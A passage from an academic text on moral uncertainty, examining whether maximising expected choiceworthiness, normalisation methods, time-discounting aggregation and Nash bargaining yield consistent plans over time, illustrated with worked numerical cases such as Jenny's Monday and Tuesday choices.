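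The first formula also shows why MEC never leads to a plan that every theory ranks below another available plan. If one plan has a higher expectation than another on every theory, it also has a higher weighted sum, whatever the exchange rates are. In Gustafsson's Case Two, for instance, MEC recommends going up after news for T1 only if a unit on T2 is worth less than half a unit on T1, and going up after news for T2 only if a unit on T2 is worth more than two units on T1, so MEC can't recommend both at any single rate.

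The proof assumes that each outcome keeps the same $v_i$ from one choice to the next. Theories that discount time differently can break this condition even when the exchange rate is fixed. The proof also assumes that each theory values a plan by its expectation, which Rico's risk-averse theory did not do. It doesn't cover the risk-weighted version of MEC, based on Lara Buchak's decision theory, that MacAskill and Ord are open to if risk weighting turns out to be the right way to handle ordinary uncertainty.

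### What moral information is worth

I. J. Good's theorem about free evidence follows almost at once. Let $a^*$ be the best option for an agent who has to choose without the news. She could also hear the news and choose $a^*$ regardless, and the second formula shows that this plan is worth exactly as much as choosing $a^*$ now. So the value of hearing the news first is

$$\sum_n P(n)\,\big[\max_a EC_n(a) - EC_n(a^*)\big].$$

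None of the brackets can be negative, because $a^*$ is one of the options in the maximum. The sum is above zero if she might hear news that would make another option strictly better. For Alice's lecture on duties to strangers, the bracket is 0.2 if the lecture supports the modest theory and 0 if it supports the demanding one, which averages to the gain of 0.1 found earlier.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the same subtraction to calculate the value of moral information, which is any argument, experience or intuition that should change someone's credence in a basic moral claim. In one of their examples, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give away. The money would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life if she spent it on bed nets, or spare 380 million hens a year in a cage if she spent it on campaigns for cage-free eggs. She is 99 per cent sure that sparing the hens has no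 value and has 1 per cent credence that each hen's year out of a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaigns therefore have an expected value of 38,000 healthy human years, which is less than that of the bed nets.

If she could find out for certain which view is right, there is a 99 per cent chance that she would still buy the nets and a 1 per cent chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million human years. The answer is therefore worth 37,000 years to her, and at the nets' price per year she should pay up to $3.7 million for it. All of this value comes from the chance that she would change her grant, so someone who knows they will ignore an argument has no such reason to pay for it. The formula assumes an agent who does what she judges best.

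The theorem implies that free information never lowers expected choiceworthiness, but how much the information is worth depends heavily on the exchange rate. In another of the book's examples, Sophie can become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30 per cent each, or work for a charity and save a hundred strangers. She is 95 per cent confident that a benefit to her family matters a hundred times as much as the same benefit to strangers, and has 5 per cent credence that the two matter equally. In the book's calculation, benefits to her family have the same value on both views. Law then has an expected choiceworthiness of 660 and the charity 595, and certainty about which view is right is worth 467. She should be willing to give up a little over sixteen years of a forty-year career to gain that certainty.

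We could equally assume that a stranger's life has the same value on both views. Law would then score about 627 and the charity 100. Certainty would be worth less than 5, so Sophie should give up no more than about three and a half months for it. Both exchange rates are constant, and she would be consistent with either one.

### An option that changes the rate and then disappears

Suppose an agent sets her exchange rate by Lockhart's proposal, afresh for each decision. She has credence 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2, and the following options:

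| | T1 (0.6) | T2 (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | −9 | 0 |

She first takes C or declines it. If she declines, she chooses between A and B.

At the start, T1's values run from −9 to 1. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. T2's values already run from 0 to 1. A therefore scores 0.6, B scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, and C scores 0, so her best plan is to decline C and take B.

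Once she declines C, T1's values run only from 0 to 1, so B's rescaled value on T1 falls from 0.9 to 0. A now scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, so she takes A. Her credences haven't changed, and she knew from the start that C would be gone by this point, so this is a lapse.

The agent switches from B to A because the exchange rate changes. At the start, one unit on T2 counts for as much as ten on T1, and after C has gone it counts for as much as one. If one unit on T2 were instead always worth *k* units on T1, she would prefer A to B whenever 0.6 is more than 0.4*k*, so whenever *k* is below 1.5, and B to A whenever *k* is above 1.5. Because *k* is fixed, her preference would be the same before and after C disappears. The rescaled rate falls from above 1.5 to below it when C disappears, even though she was never going to choose C.

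T1 ranks A above the planned B, so the agent hasn't chosen something that every theory ranks lower. The theories therefore disagree about whether keeping to B is worthwhile, since it is worth up to one unit on T2 but is a loss on T1. By the rule she uses at the start, though, she would accept some loss to bind herself to B. If binding herself lowered the value of B by half a unit on each theory, B would still score 0.71, against 0.6 for the A she would otherwise end up with.

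If switching carries a small loss, the agent can end up worse off on both theories. Suppose she holds A and can switch between A and B at either stage, losing 0.1 on each theory per switch. While C is available, she plans to switch to B and keep it. Rescaling over every outcome she could end up with, including these losses, gives that plan a score of about 0.93 and keeping A about 0.67. Once C is unavailable, she switches back to A. She then has A minus 0.2 on both theories, though she could have kept A without loss. An agent who foresaw that she would switch back would keep A.

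Good's theorem fails here too. Suppose there is an even chance that C has already gone, and that she rescales over every option that may still be open. If she chooses without checking, she takes B, which is worth 0.94 on her present scale. If she checks, she will still take B if C remains, but if C has gone she will take A, which is worth 0.6 on that scale. Checking therefore lowers her expected value to 0.77, and she has reason to pay not to find out. With a fixed rate, finding out whether an option she would never take has gone would not change her expected value.

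Other ways of rescaling over the open options have the same kind of problem. *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord 2020) proves that they can all produce circular choices even when the credences stay the same. In its example, an agent has credence 0.4 in a theory that values options X, Y and Z at 0, 1 and 2, credence 0.3 in one that values them at 2, 0 and 1, and credence 0.3 in one that values them at 1, 2 and 0. When only two options are open, rescaling preserves only which of the two each theory prefers. The agent therefore chooses Y over X and Z over Y, each with 0.7 of her credence in favour, and then X over Z with 0.6. At a fixed one-to-one rate, X, Y and Z score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so there is no circle.

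### Rescaling over every possible option

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call methods "narrow" if they use only the options currently available. They prefer a "broad" form of variance normalisation, which uses every set of options the agent might face, weighted by its probability. Some decisions can then matter more than others under a given theory. Telling a lie, for example, can be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian.

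Weights taken from the agent's current credences would change as she learned more, and so would the exchange rate. According to the article, she could then choose one option even though she knew she would later wish she had chosen another. The article instead uses her fundamental prior, which stays the same. In the A, B, C example, suppose her prior gives equal weight to the three options and none to anything else. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 4.5 on T1 and 0.47 on T2, so a unit on T2 is worth about 9.5 units on T1. When C disappears, her prior and the exchange rate stay the same, so she takes B as planned.

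This remedy restores consistency, but nobody can say, even roughly, how an option compares with every other possible option. It also doesn't answer Gustafsson's objection that a past prior shouldn't determine what someone ought to do now. Gustafsson adds Marcus Pivato's complaint, from a 2021 review, that the book neither motivates nor justifies the measure and introduces it only because its theory needs it.

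Normalising by variance requires a measure over the options, because variance otherwise depends on how we count them. In the book's example, one theory values four options at 18, 16, 6 and 0 and another values them at 10, 4, 4 and 22, so both have a variance of 54. If we count the last option as two, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the exchange rate between the theories changes. With a measure, the two new options share the weight of the old one, so the variances and the exchange rate stay the same.

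Gustafsson replies that the measure doesn't help when the agent gains a further option that is just as good as an existing one on every theory. If the new option has the same weight as each of the others and the agent still rescales over the available options, the variances again become 59.2 and 66.2. The exchange rate then shifts by about 5 per cent, enough to reverse a close decision. So anyone who combines a prior with a narrow method still has an exchange rate that changes with the available options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, states more generally that no normalisation that respects unanimous rankings is independent of irrelevant alternatives, unless one theory dictates the result.

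In their book with Bykvist, published in the same year as the article, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer narrow methods instead. One practical reason is that an agent can at least estimate how the options in front of her compare. They accept that narrow methods violate contraction consistency, the condition that removing an option the agent wouldn't choose should not change her choice. In their example, Jason, a manager, is choosing between three job applicants. The Borda rule picks the third, but if the first withdraws, it picks the second.

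They give two reasons for not worrying about this. First, Arif Ahmed has argued that agents with circular choices can avoid money pumps, although Gustafsson thinks a little backward induction (working out one's last choice first) defeats the argument. Second, theories can't misreport their rankings as voters can. Neither reason helps with the A, B, C example, which involves no circle and no false report. Jason's case is the same problem without the sequence. If he had planned to hire the third applicant and the first then withdrew, as he knew would happen, he would abandon his plan.

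MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also say that a narrow method makes no claim about how the theories really compare, so it doesn't produce inconsistent comparisons. This is a fair answer to the objection that the method contradicts itself about moral value, but the agent's plan and her later choice conflict whether or not the exchange rate describes anything real.

### Credences that differ from option to option

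The proof also assumes that at any one choice the agent has a single credence in each theory and uses it for every option. Szabo and Modgil drop this assumption in *Accounting for Context*. In their example, a small firefighting robot can save only one of two burning hospital rooms. The left room contains insulin that many patients may need if a blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient.

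They argue that a hurried forecast about the blockade is unreliable, so the robot should give less credence to a theory that relies on forecasts when it evaluates the left room, though not necessarily when it evaluates the right. One of their methods multiplies the theory's credence by a reliability factor, and the other caps the credence at that factor. Both then rescale the credences separately for each option so that they add up to 1.

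In a variant of the case, Szabo and Modgil use two theories. Act utilitarianism values the left room at 1 and the right room at 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules in familiar situations and calculates consequences in new ones, values them at 4 and 3. The robot uses credences of 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, which scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and credences of 0.13 and 0.87 for the right room, which scores 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. MEC therefore recommends the right room, although both theories rank the left room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires a rule to rank one option above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that any method of adjusting credences can violate the principle if it can produce any set of credences, as both of theirs can.

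They defend the result by comparing it to Simpson's paradox. At Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments with low admission rates. The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. Whatever single pair of credences the robot uses, the left room scores one unit more than the right. Doubt about whether the insulin is needed is uncertainty about the facts, so it should lower the value that a utilitarian theory expects from saving it. Ordinary MEC can make that correction without changing the credence in utilitarianism, and if the correction is large enough, the theories will no longer agree on the left room.

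### What a constant rate costs

With a fixed exchange rate, a theory with very high stakes can settle almost every decision. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and puts her remaining credence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has the same value on both views, a lie is in expectation as bad as about 10⁹⁴ deaths, so she shouldn't lie even to save billions of people.

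If the prohibition has no upper limit, the calculation fails. MacAskill and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie and has 1 per cent credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. But he should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, so neither option has a defined expected value. Their main reply is that the same problem arises outside morality, for example for someone with a tiny credence in an infinitely good heaven.

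They also suggest that Doug should be unsure about the exchange rate. The value of a life could be the same under absolutism and utilitarianism, or the wrongness of a lie could be. In the second case, a life has only infinitesimal value under absolutism, while under utilitarianism saving ten lives is 100 times as important as not lying. If Doug's credence in utilitarianism with the second rate is more than a 99th of his credence in absolutism, he should lie according to MEC. A little doubt about the rate can therefore override an absolute prohibition, but neither theory determines how much doubt he should have.

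Methods that give theories equal influence limit this kind of domination, but how well depends on what they equalise. Equalising the range over all possible options does badly. Suppose one theory puts almost every act at one of two extremes, right or absolutely wrong, and the other is a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Equalising their ranges makes a lie on the first theory as bad as that outcome on the second. In the article's example, someone with only 1 per cent credence in the first theory therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door under this method. Equalising the variance gives the first theory a smaller range, because so many of its values lie at the extremes. Broad variance normalisation therefore offers consistency and some protection from extreme theories, if the agent has a usable prior.

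Other proposals try to derive the exchange rate from the theories themselves. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys several of them. Jacob Ross looks for a pair of outcomes that two theories don't disagree about and uses the difference between them as a common unit. This works well for theories that are nearly the same. As MacAskill and Ord point out, Peter Singer's view that we have strong duties to the global poor can match common-sense morality in every other respect, in which case giving clearly matters more on Singer's view.

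This principle works less well for utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Both hold that saving two people with equal prospects is twice as good as saving one, so we could treat saving the second person as equally valuable on both. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord test this with a drug that gives people nine more years and a prioritarian theory that values a life at the square root of the years lived. If the patients are aged 16, saving the second is worth √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian theory and 9 on the utilitarian one. If they are aged 64, it is worth √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 on the prioritarian theory and still 9 on the utilitarian one. One prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second. An agent who set the rate this way for each group of patients would have a shifting rate again, even though she used the same principle every time.

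Gustafsson criticises two more ambitious proposals. One starts with the agent's overall judgements about what is better, given her moral uncertainty. If these judgements satisfy the axioms of expected utility and never go against a ranking shared by all the moral theories, they imply a set of exchange rates. But many sets of judgements meet these conditions and recommend different choices, so picking one set is still arbitrary.

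The other proposal, from MacAskill, is that moral value is an absolute quantity like electric charge, so every theory already measures it on the same scale. Gustafsson replies that there would then be many versions of utilitarianism that rank everything identically and differ only in how much value they assign. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support all of them equally, so how an agent divides her credence between them would be as arbitrary as an exchange rate.

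Even an arbitrary rate is enough for consistency, because the proof relies only on the rate staying the same. In the A, B, C example, an agent with *k* = 10 always prefers B and one with *k* = 1 always prefers A. Both are consistent, although they have the same credences and act in opposite ways. We therefore can't use the consistency test to decide which rate to use.

An agent may still have grounds to revise her rate. Suppose she is unsure of the size of T2's unit and divides her 0.4 credence equally between two versions of T2, with *k* = 1 and *k* = 10. If we count the versions as separate theories, the proof still applies. Her average rate is 5.5, so she prefers B. If a new argument moved her credences to 0.38 for *k* = 1 and 0.02 for *k* = 10, the average would fall to 1.45 and she would switch to A. She could have planned this switch from the start, so it would count as learning. But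 Gustafsson finds it hard to see how there could be a good argument for one version of a theory over another that differs only in scale. If he is right, an agent can never learn anything that justifies a new rate, and any revision that changes what she does is a lapse.

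## A patient theory and an impatient one

An exchange rate can shift just because time passes, even if an agent's credences and options stay the same and she learns nothing. Suppose she has credence 1/2 in each of two theories that agree about everything except whether the timing of benefits matters. On the patient theory, a benefit counts the same in any year, while on the impatient theory it counts 10 per cent less for each year it lies in the future. Economists call this a rate of pure time preference, meaning a discount on well-being only because it comes later.

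### A reversal with nothing learned

In year 10 she will choose between 100 units of benefit immediately and 104 units a year later. The two theories agree on the value of a present benefit, so she uses that value to put them on a common scale and then applies MEC.

| | Patient theory | Impatient theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen from year 0: 100 in year 10 | 100 | 34.9 | 67.4 |
| Seen from year 0: 104 in year 11 | 104 | 32.6 | 68.3 |
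| Seen from year 10: 100 now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Seen from year 10: 104 next year | 104 | 93.6 | 98.8 |

In year 0 she plans to wait for the 104. In year 10, if she equates the theories' units again, this time for benefits in year 10, she takes the 100. Neither theory's ranking has changed. The patient theory favors waiting by 4 units throughout, but the impatient theory's preference for the earlier benefit grows from 2.2 units to 6.4 as the choice gets closer.

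Averaging the theories also gives her a discount rate that falls the further ahead she looks. Seen from year 0, it is 5 per cent between years 0 and 1, 2.6 per cent between years 10 and 11, and 0.4 per cent between years 30 and 31. Waiting a year for 4 per cent more is worthwhile only if that year's discount is below about 3.8 per cent. So as long as the choice is at least five years away, she plans to wait, but in year 6 she changes her mind.

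This is a lapse. As in the A, B, C example, paying to switch and then to switch back can leave her worse off on both theories. If she starts with a claim to the 100 units, she would pay half a unit in year 0 to exchange it for the later 104, and one unit in year 10 to switch back.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an artificial agent that puts off work every day. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses 10 per cent of its value with each day of delay. If the agent adds the two values, playing today and working every day after that scores 3.2, working from the start scores 3, and playing for ever scores 1. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Because the scores are the same the next day, it plays again and never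 starts work.

### Setting the rate once or every year

The agent with two moral theories can avoid the reversal by equating the units for year 0 and keeping that rate. In year 10, a present unit on the impatient theory then counts for only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of a unit on the patient one. The impatient theory's effective weight, its share of the total weight when she compares benefits from year *t* onwards, is

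$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^t}{0.5 \times 0.9^t + 0.5}.$$

The impatient theory's share of the weight is 50 per cent in year 0, about 26 per cent in year 10 and 4 per cent in year 30, although her credence in it stays at 1/2. With the year-10 weights, 104 units in year 11 are worth 101.3 units in year 10, so she waits as planned. The consistency proof for MEC applies to her because each theory gives each outcome a value that doesn't change over time.

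If she re-anchors the rate every year, the theories always have equal weight in the present and she treats all dates alike, but she doesn't carry out her plans. Both methods start from a sensible idea. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney proposes comparing theories within classes that share strong enough principles, and these two share every principle except the one about time. But the value they agree on is that of a present benefit, and which date is present keeps changing.

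A rate of 10 per cent is far higher than most experts would defend. Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes a survey by Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje in which the most common answer for pure time preference was zero, the median 0.5 per cent and the mean 1.1 per cent. At 1.1 per cent the drift is slower, and the impatient theory's effective weight would take about a century to fall from 50 to 25 per cent.

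Even with lower rates, the drift ends with the most patient theory in which she has any credence. Some philosophers defend negative rates. *Why We Should Negatively Discount the Well-Being of Future Generations* (2024) argues that future people will probably be more morally deserving than we are, so under moral uncertainty there is reason to give their well-being priority. Suppose she has 99 per cent credence in a zero rate and 1 per cent in a theory on which benefits count 1 per cent more for each year of delay. If the rate is anchored once, the second theory has half the weight after about 460 years.

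### The theorem about groups

Economists know this problem from groups whose members differ in patience. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv 2011, published in 2015) opens with a couple, Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8 a day. Each day's delay halves a benefit's value for him and reduces it to four fifths for her. If they add up their values, they choose 10 units each today over 15 each tomorrow, by 20 to 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, they choose the 15, by 13.35 to 13.

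The theorem covers any group that shares one stream of consumption, with an amount $c_t$ between 0 and 1 in each period. Person $i$ values the stream at $\sum_t \delta_i^t u_i(c_t)$, where the discount factor $\delta_i$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and $u_i$ is increasing and twice continuously differentiable. A collective utility function gives each stream a single number, based on these preferences. Jackson and Yariv impose three conditions on it:

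- It is twice continuously differentiable.
- It respects unanimity, so it never ranks one stream below another that everyone likes less.
- It is time consistent in their sense. Putting the same consumption in front of two streams never changes how they rank, and neither does changing what they have in common in any other stretch of periods.

They prove that such a function must discount at exactly one member's rate. If members with the same discount factor also have the same preferences, the function must coincide with that member's. They call this dictatorship, but the dictator doesn't have to be named beforehand. Pakhnin (2021) points out in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that a rule that always follows the member with the median discount factor also counts as dictatorship.

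The theorem rules out discounting everything at 5 per cent, an obvious compromise for the agent with two theories. The compromise works well for single benefits, since she would always take 100 units over 104 a year later and would never go against a ranking that both theories share. But suppose someone offers her a change that adds 901.5 units this year, removes 1,900 next year and adds 1,000 the year after. On the patient theory the change is worth 901.5 − 1,900 + 1,000 = 1.5. On the impatient theory it is worth 901.5 − 1,710 + 810, also 1.5. At 5 per cent it is worth 901.5 − 1,805 + 902.5 = −1, so she would turn down something that both theories favour. Jackson and Yariv's proof constructs cases like this for any collective rate that isn't some member's own.

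The patient theory has a discount factor of 1, so strictly the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem would apply to a theory that discounted by a thousandth of a per cent a year, which would give practically the same numbers.

### Time consistency and time invariance

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's condition combines two requirements, neither of which is time consistency in the usual sense. Stationarity holds if putting off two streams by the same time never changes how they rank from a given date. Time invariance holds if the ranking depends only on how far away things are, not on the date of the judgement. Together these imply time consistency, but an agent can be time consistent without them.

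The agent with two theories violates stationarity in year 0, no matter how she sets her discount rate later, because she prefers 100 now to 104 in a year but prefers 104 in year 11 to 100 in year 10. Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third, so she must also lack at least one of the other two.

Millner and Heal consider a group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' discounted utilities, where at least two members with different discount factors always have positive weight. They prove that the group is time consistent if and only if each member's weight changes in proportion to that member's discount factor raised to the power of the time elapsed, and time invariant if and only if the weights stay constant. The first condition gives the drift from 50 to 4 per cent, and the second describes re-anchoring every year. So Jackson and Yariv's theorem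 shows that a group that gives weight to more than one member must either break its plans or let its weights drift.

Pitis derives the same drift in a different way, for objectives instead of people. If the combined agent maximises expected utility, is indifferent between options that are equally good by every objective, and keeps its weights fixed, then it can be dynamically consistent only if the objectives share a discount factor. The agent can avoid the drift by multiplying each weight by its objective's discount factor at every step. After one day of play, the weights are then 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so starting work scores 2.7 and another day of play scores 2.68.

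Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose payments for groups with differing discount factors. Three quarters of them were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent by the paper's definition. Millner and Heal object that each subject made only one-off choices, so the experiment is evidence against stationarity but not evidence that anyone abandons a plan. They think a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues supports drifting weights, because many households' purchases fit a consistent plan with such weights.

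### From people to theories

The mathematics applies unchanged to theories within one agent. Jackson and Yariv suggest that the members could be different motives in one person, and a single agent's theories evaluate a common stream. However, the reasons for preferring one property to the other apply less well to a single agent.

Millner and Heal defend time consistency with the case of Ada and Bertha, 60-year-old twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada, who is impatient, spends most of hers in ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner with constant weights would later move some of Bertha's savings to Ada, because the planner considers only the future and gives the twins equal claims to it. Most people would find this unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed her money. This objection doesn't apply to moral theories. If an agent spends as the impatient theory recommends in year 0, the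 theory receives no benefit that could justify giving it less weight in year 30.

The twins' case also has a natural starting date, the day of the inheritance, which an agent with moral doubts lacks. If two agents have the same credences and face the same choice today, but one fixed her exchange rate thirty years ago and the other fixes hers now, the impatient theory has an effective weight of 4 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the second. The choice of date is therefore as arbitrary as the choice of exchange rate, and it can matter a great deal.

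Millner and Heal think time invariance better describes a country where each generation decides how much oil to extract, because earlier generations have no say. An agent's later self is in a similar position, since it makes the choice when the time comes. But Millner and Heal offer their claim as a prediction about politics, and say it doesn't show what a group ought to do.

Work on generations also offers a way round Jackson and Yariv's theorem. Feng and Ke, whose results Pakhnin reviews, require a planner to follow a unanimous ranking only if every member of every generation shares it, including those not yet born. A single constant discount rate can then be acceptable. In the three-payment example, someone judging from next year would count only the loss of 1,900 and the later gain of 1,000, and would object. This excuses a planner for turning the change down, because next year's generation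 loses by it. The excuse is weaker for one agent, because the 901.5 units were still a benefit to her on both theories, even though she can no longer affect them next year.

Weights on people also differ from credences because a planner decides how much each person counts, whereas an agent's credences should follow the evidence. *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (Millner 2020) comes closer to the agent's situation. Its planners each favour one theory of how to value the future but accept that they may change their minds. They all agree on the long-run discount rate, even though they disagree about the theory.

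### What binding would do

The rule the agent uses in year 0 gives her reason to bind herself to wait for the 104, and by that rule she would give up as much as 0.9 units to do so. Binding herself gains 4 units on the patient theory but loses 2.2 on the impatient one.

If she bound all her decisions to the year-0 rate, she would eventually act almost wholly on the patient theory. In year 30 she would wait a year for any gain above 0.4 per cent, while an agent who re-anchors would need more than 5 per cent. If she could invest benefits at 1 per cent a year, from year 21 she would reinvest all of them for as long as the investment stayed open.

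New evidence would do little to stop this. Suppose that by year 30 she had heard excellent arguments for the impatient theory and her credence in it had risen to 90 per cent. The theory's effective weight would be only 28 per cent, and her credence in it would have to reach about 96 per cent for the two theories to count equally. She would be updating correctly and carrying out her plan, but acting mostly on a theory she thought was probably false.

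The case for binding is that, on the impatient theory, what happens in year 30 matters very little when judged from year 0, so little is lost by neglecting it. Judged from year 30 on the same theory, those events matter fully. The two judgements rank the options identically and differ only in scale, so the impatient theory doesn't settle which of them should fix the exchange rate between the two theories.

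Pitis suggests a compromise in which the agent lets its early weights fade by mixing the drifted weights with its starting ones at each step. In a numerical test, the agent's taste for play changed over the first ten steps. Judged by the first step's preferences, full commitment to them scored 3.200 and no commitment scored 2.635. With 98 per cent of the mix on the drifted weights, the agent scored 3.198 and still moved to its new pattern of play eventually. This works because both objectives discount heavily, so the distant future hardly matters by the first step's preferences. Under a patient theory that doesn't discount, a lapse in year 300 is as bad as one in year 10, and an agent who let her binding fade would only postpone the loss.

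## Two decisions in a row, settled by bargaining

The agent with a patient and an impatient theory could not commit to her plan without favoring one theory, because keeping to it was better according to one and worse according to the other. Bargaining can produce a plan that both theories rank far above what happens without the plan, but an agent who bargains again at each choice may still fail to carry it out.

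### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people. She has credence 1/2 in each of two theories, total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Each cell lists the utilitarian value first and the common-sense value second.

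| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

On the utilitarian theory, killing is better than letting the two die by 1 unit, and the extinction work is better than the homeless support by 19. On the common-sense theory, letting the two die is better by 19 units and the homeless support by 1. The first choice therefore matters much more on the common-sense theory, and the second much more on the utilitarian theory.

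Suppose first that Jenny bargains over all four combinations at once, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call a grand-world model. They use the anti-utopia disagreement point, which here is −10 on both theories. Letting the two die and funding the extinction work gains 19 over that point on each theory. If she mixes in a chance *t* of killing the one instead, the gains become 19 + *t* and 19 − 19*t*, and their product falls as *t* rises from zero. A chance of supporting the homeless people also lowers it. The Nash solution is therefore to choose that first combination, worth (9, 9), with certainty, and this holds for any credence in the utilitarian theory between 5 and 95 per cent.

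In a small-world model, she bargains over the killing and the money separately. Each choice then has two options, and the theories disagree about which is better, so the rule has her toss a fair coin for each choice, whatever the stakes. All four combinations are equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on both theories. A quarter of the time she kills one person and gives the money to the homeless, although this is 18 units worse than the compromise on both theories.

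Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining. Nobody can bargain over her whole life at once, so a usable rule has to work with partial descriptions of her situation, and they see no principled way to choose among these. MEC with a fixed exchange rate avoids the problem if the theories agree that the two issues are separable. If one common-sense unit is worth between 1/19 and 19 utilitarian units, Jenny lets the two die and funds the extinction work, whether she makes the choices together or one by one.

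The versions of MEC that rescale theories over the available options don't avoid this problem, as Kaczmarek and colleagues note. If Jenny rescales the theories separately for each choice, the gap between her two options is the same size under both theories, so she is indifferent both times. If she rescales over the four combinations, the compromise is clearly best. In the 2024 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it an open question whether bargaining or this kind of MEC is better.

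### Monday and Tuesday

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't put the two choices in order. Suppose Jenny faces the choice about killing on Monday and the one about money on Tuesday, and knows this in advance. On Monday she bargains over whole plans, settles on the compromise and lets the two people die. On Tuesday two outcomes remain, (9, 9) and (−10, 10). If she bargains afresh, the worst remaining values are −10 and 9, and the Nash solution is again to toss a fair coin. The toss has an expected value of −0.5 on the utilitarian theory and 9.5 on the common-sense one.

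This is a lapse, since she has learned nothing new and the plan covered Tuesday. It loses 9.5 units on the utilitarian theory and gains half a unit on the common-sense theory.

We can imagine the plan as a trade between representatives of the two theories. The utilitarian representative gave way on Monday, losing 1 unit, in return for gaining 19 units on Tuesday. By Tuesday the common-sense representative has already received everything due under the trade, and the utilitarian representative has nothing left to offer. A deal within a single decision avoids this problem because both sides get their share when the agent acts.

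Now suppose that on Monday Jenny can predict how Tuesday will go. Letting the two die leads to (−0.5, 9.5). Killing the one leads to a coin toss between (10, −10) and (−9, −9), which has an expected value of (0.5, −9.5). The utilitarian representative would lose a unit by giving way and get nothing in return, so the representatives disagree about Monday's choice and have no trade to make. The rule settles the choice with a fair coin, and the whole sequence has an expected value of (0, 0). The result would be the same if the money came first.

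So foresight leaves her with something that both theories rank 9 units below the plan she can no longer rely on. On Monday both representatives would vote to bind her to the plan, and each would accept any loss smaller than 9 units to do so. (Jenny might also keep to the plan without being forced, if an agent can do that.)

The lapse happened because the disagreement point moved between Monday and Tuesday. If Jenny had kept Monday's point of (−10, −10), funding the extinction work on Tuesday would still have gained 19 on each theory, and giving any probability to supporting the homeless people would have lowered the product of the gains. More generally, the Nash solution satisfies contraction consistency while the disagreement point is fixed, so removing options it doesn't use never changes it. Moving through a decision tree without chance events only removes options. A fixed disagreement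 point therefore makes an agent consistent in such trees, as a fixed exchange rate does under MEC.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a moving disagreement point in a single choice. Abdullah has to choose between four grant applications, and he is unsure whether utilitarianism should count all sentient animals or only humans. Cash transfers to poor communities are worth 10 on both views. Leaflets promoting veganism are worth 20 if all animals count and 0 if only humans do. In the same order, eradicating a local disease is worth 15 and 9, and injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals is worth −50 and 0.

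Nobody would fund the rat experiment, but it can affect Abdullah's choice if he lets it help set the disagreement point. If he has equal credence in the two views, the point is then (−50, 0), and he favors the cash transfers, whose product is 600, over the eradication project, whose product is 585. If the applicant withdraws, the point becomes (10, 0), the product for the cash transfers falls to zero, and he funds the eradication project. If he knew that the applicant would withdraw, this would be the same kind of lapse as Jenny's.

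Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the point by looking only at undominated options, meaning those for which no other option is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. The rat experiment then has no effect. This doesn't help Jenny, because on Monday she loses the option of killing the one and funding the extinction work, which is undominated because it is the best combination on the utilitarian theory.

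Keeping the original disagreement point helps Jenny but violates separability. Under the same rule, someone with her credences who arrives on Tuesday with the same $1 million, but never faced Monday's choice, tosses a coin. Jenny instead funds the extinction work because of something she could have done the day before. She also needs a date on which the bargaining began. If it began on Sunday, with some other choice that she has since made, the disagreement point may be different again. The same problem of the starting date arose for theories with different discount rates, and bargaining theory has no answer to it either.

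### After the coin has landed

Fixing the disagreement point doesn't prevent inconsistency over time when the solution is a lottery. Suppose Jenny's only decision is what to do with the money, so the rule has her toss a fair coin. If the coin lands in favour of the homeless people and she applies the rule again, the rule recommends another toss, because nothing else has changed. In the same way, tossing again kept looking best to the decider with one good to give to Robbie or Bobbie.

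The cause is a feature of the Nash product. Choosing the option with the highest product is equivalent to choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_i p_i \log\big(E[u_i] - d_i\big),$$

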